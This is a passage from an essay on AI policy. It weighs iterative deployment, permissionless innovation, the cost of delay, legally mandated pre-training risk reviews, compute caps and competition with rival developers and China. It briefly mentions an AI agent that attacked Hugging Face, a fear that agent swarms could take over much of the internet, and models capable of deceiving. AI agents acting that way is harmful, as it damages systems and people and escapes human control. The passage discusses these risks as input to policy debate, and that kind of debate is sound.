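Its experience gives this some support. For example, limited use of its long-running agent exposed behaviour that its tests had missed. But iterative deployment works only if the harm shows up soon after release, while the company can still withdraw the model. And if a company compares each model only with the last one, iterative deployment becomes piecemeal approval.

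Some people would go further and let developers try out new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls this permissionless innovation. There is evidence that legal uncertainty can discourage invention. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by about a third after suppliers of the materials faced a greater risk of lawsuits. Patents are only a rough measure of useful inventions, but the decline may have left patients without some treatments.

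Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose that AI will eventually save 100,000 lives a year and that a six-week delay postpones all of this benefit. The delay would then lead to about 11,500 deaths. To outweigh them, it would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people by at least 0.12 percentage points. The main disagreement is whether six weeks can do this, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

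The argument for waiting for evidence looks stronger for the past than for the present. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in large AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo think in hindsight that the call was premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, because the early models couldn't act or deceive well enough for anyone to study those dangers in them. He compares trying to do so to learning human psychology from bacteria.

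He now believes that waiting has become worthwhile, since researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Waiting would have taught them much less before such models were built. He has also begun to worry that AI is speeding up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He grants that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so someone who wants evidence of harm before making rules could reasonably say that it isn't enough. But if the next incident could be far worse, waiting for serious harm before making rules may mean acting too late.

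### Gates set by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He instead proposes a law that would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it. Independent testers would examine the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block the model's release or its training.

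NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system in which a model that reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could go further. This comes close to staged approval, and the checkpoints come early enough to catch a danger that arises before any customer has the model. Amodei hasn't said what the levels should be.

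The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts that the reviews would stop anything. The leading companies already test their models, and it is hard to write a requirement for risk reports that an unwilling company couldn't satisfy on paper. According to the post, companies that have already let evaluators in haven't given them quite the access that was promised.

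Lifland supports the power to block a model but expects constant disputes over its use, since nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would limit the speed of development more directly, and inspectors could check compliance without judging how dangerous a model is. It would also slow down harmless research, and companies that found more efficient methods could still advance quickly under it.

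### When a rival takes the step

A developer that declines a dangerous step can't stop others from taking it. In the earlier example, society gains 50 if the only developer starts with a tenth of users. If a second developer releases a model that would do the same harm or good to everyone on the same day, most of that gain disappears, because the harm the first developer wanted to avoid happens anyway. The first developer also loses customers.

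Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a company's three-month lead. Mathur reports that Amodei puts American models six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American developer waited six weeks, none would lose ground to another, and the country would lose between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead. The same delay therefore does much less harm to the industry's competitive position than to a single company's, which is a strong argument for common rules.

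Rivals aren't always as certain to act, or as quick, as this argument assumes. Anthropic's partners had four months to repair their systems before the public could use a Mythos-class model, and that time was useful even if competitors caught up later. A cautious company can also influence others. Amodei says that when job applicants chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice and told the companies they had turned down, those companies became more interested in the practice. He admits a tension in this strategy, because Anthropic has the most influence when it is ahead, and staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

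Lifland doubts that an American lead of less than a year leaves enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he would keep the chip export controls that help preserve the lead. Both proposals depend on being able to detect cheating, because a country that secretly trained a model during a pause would gain the time that the others gave up.
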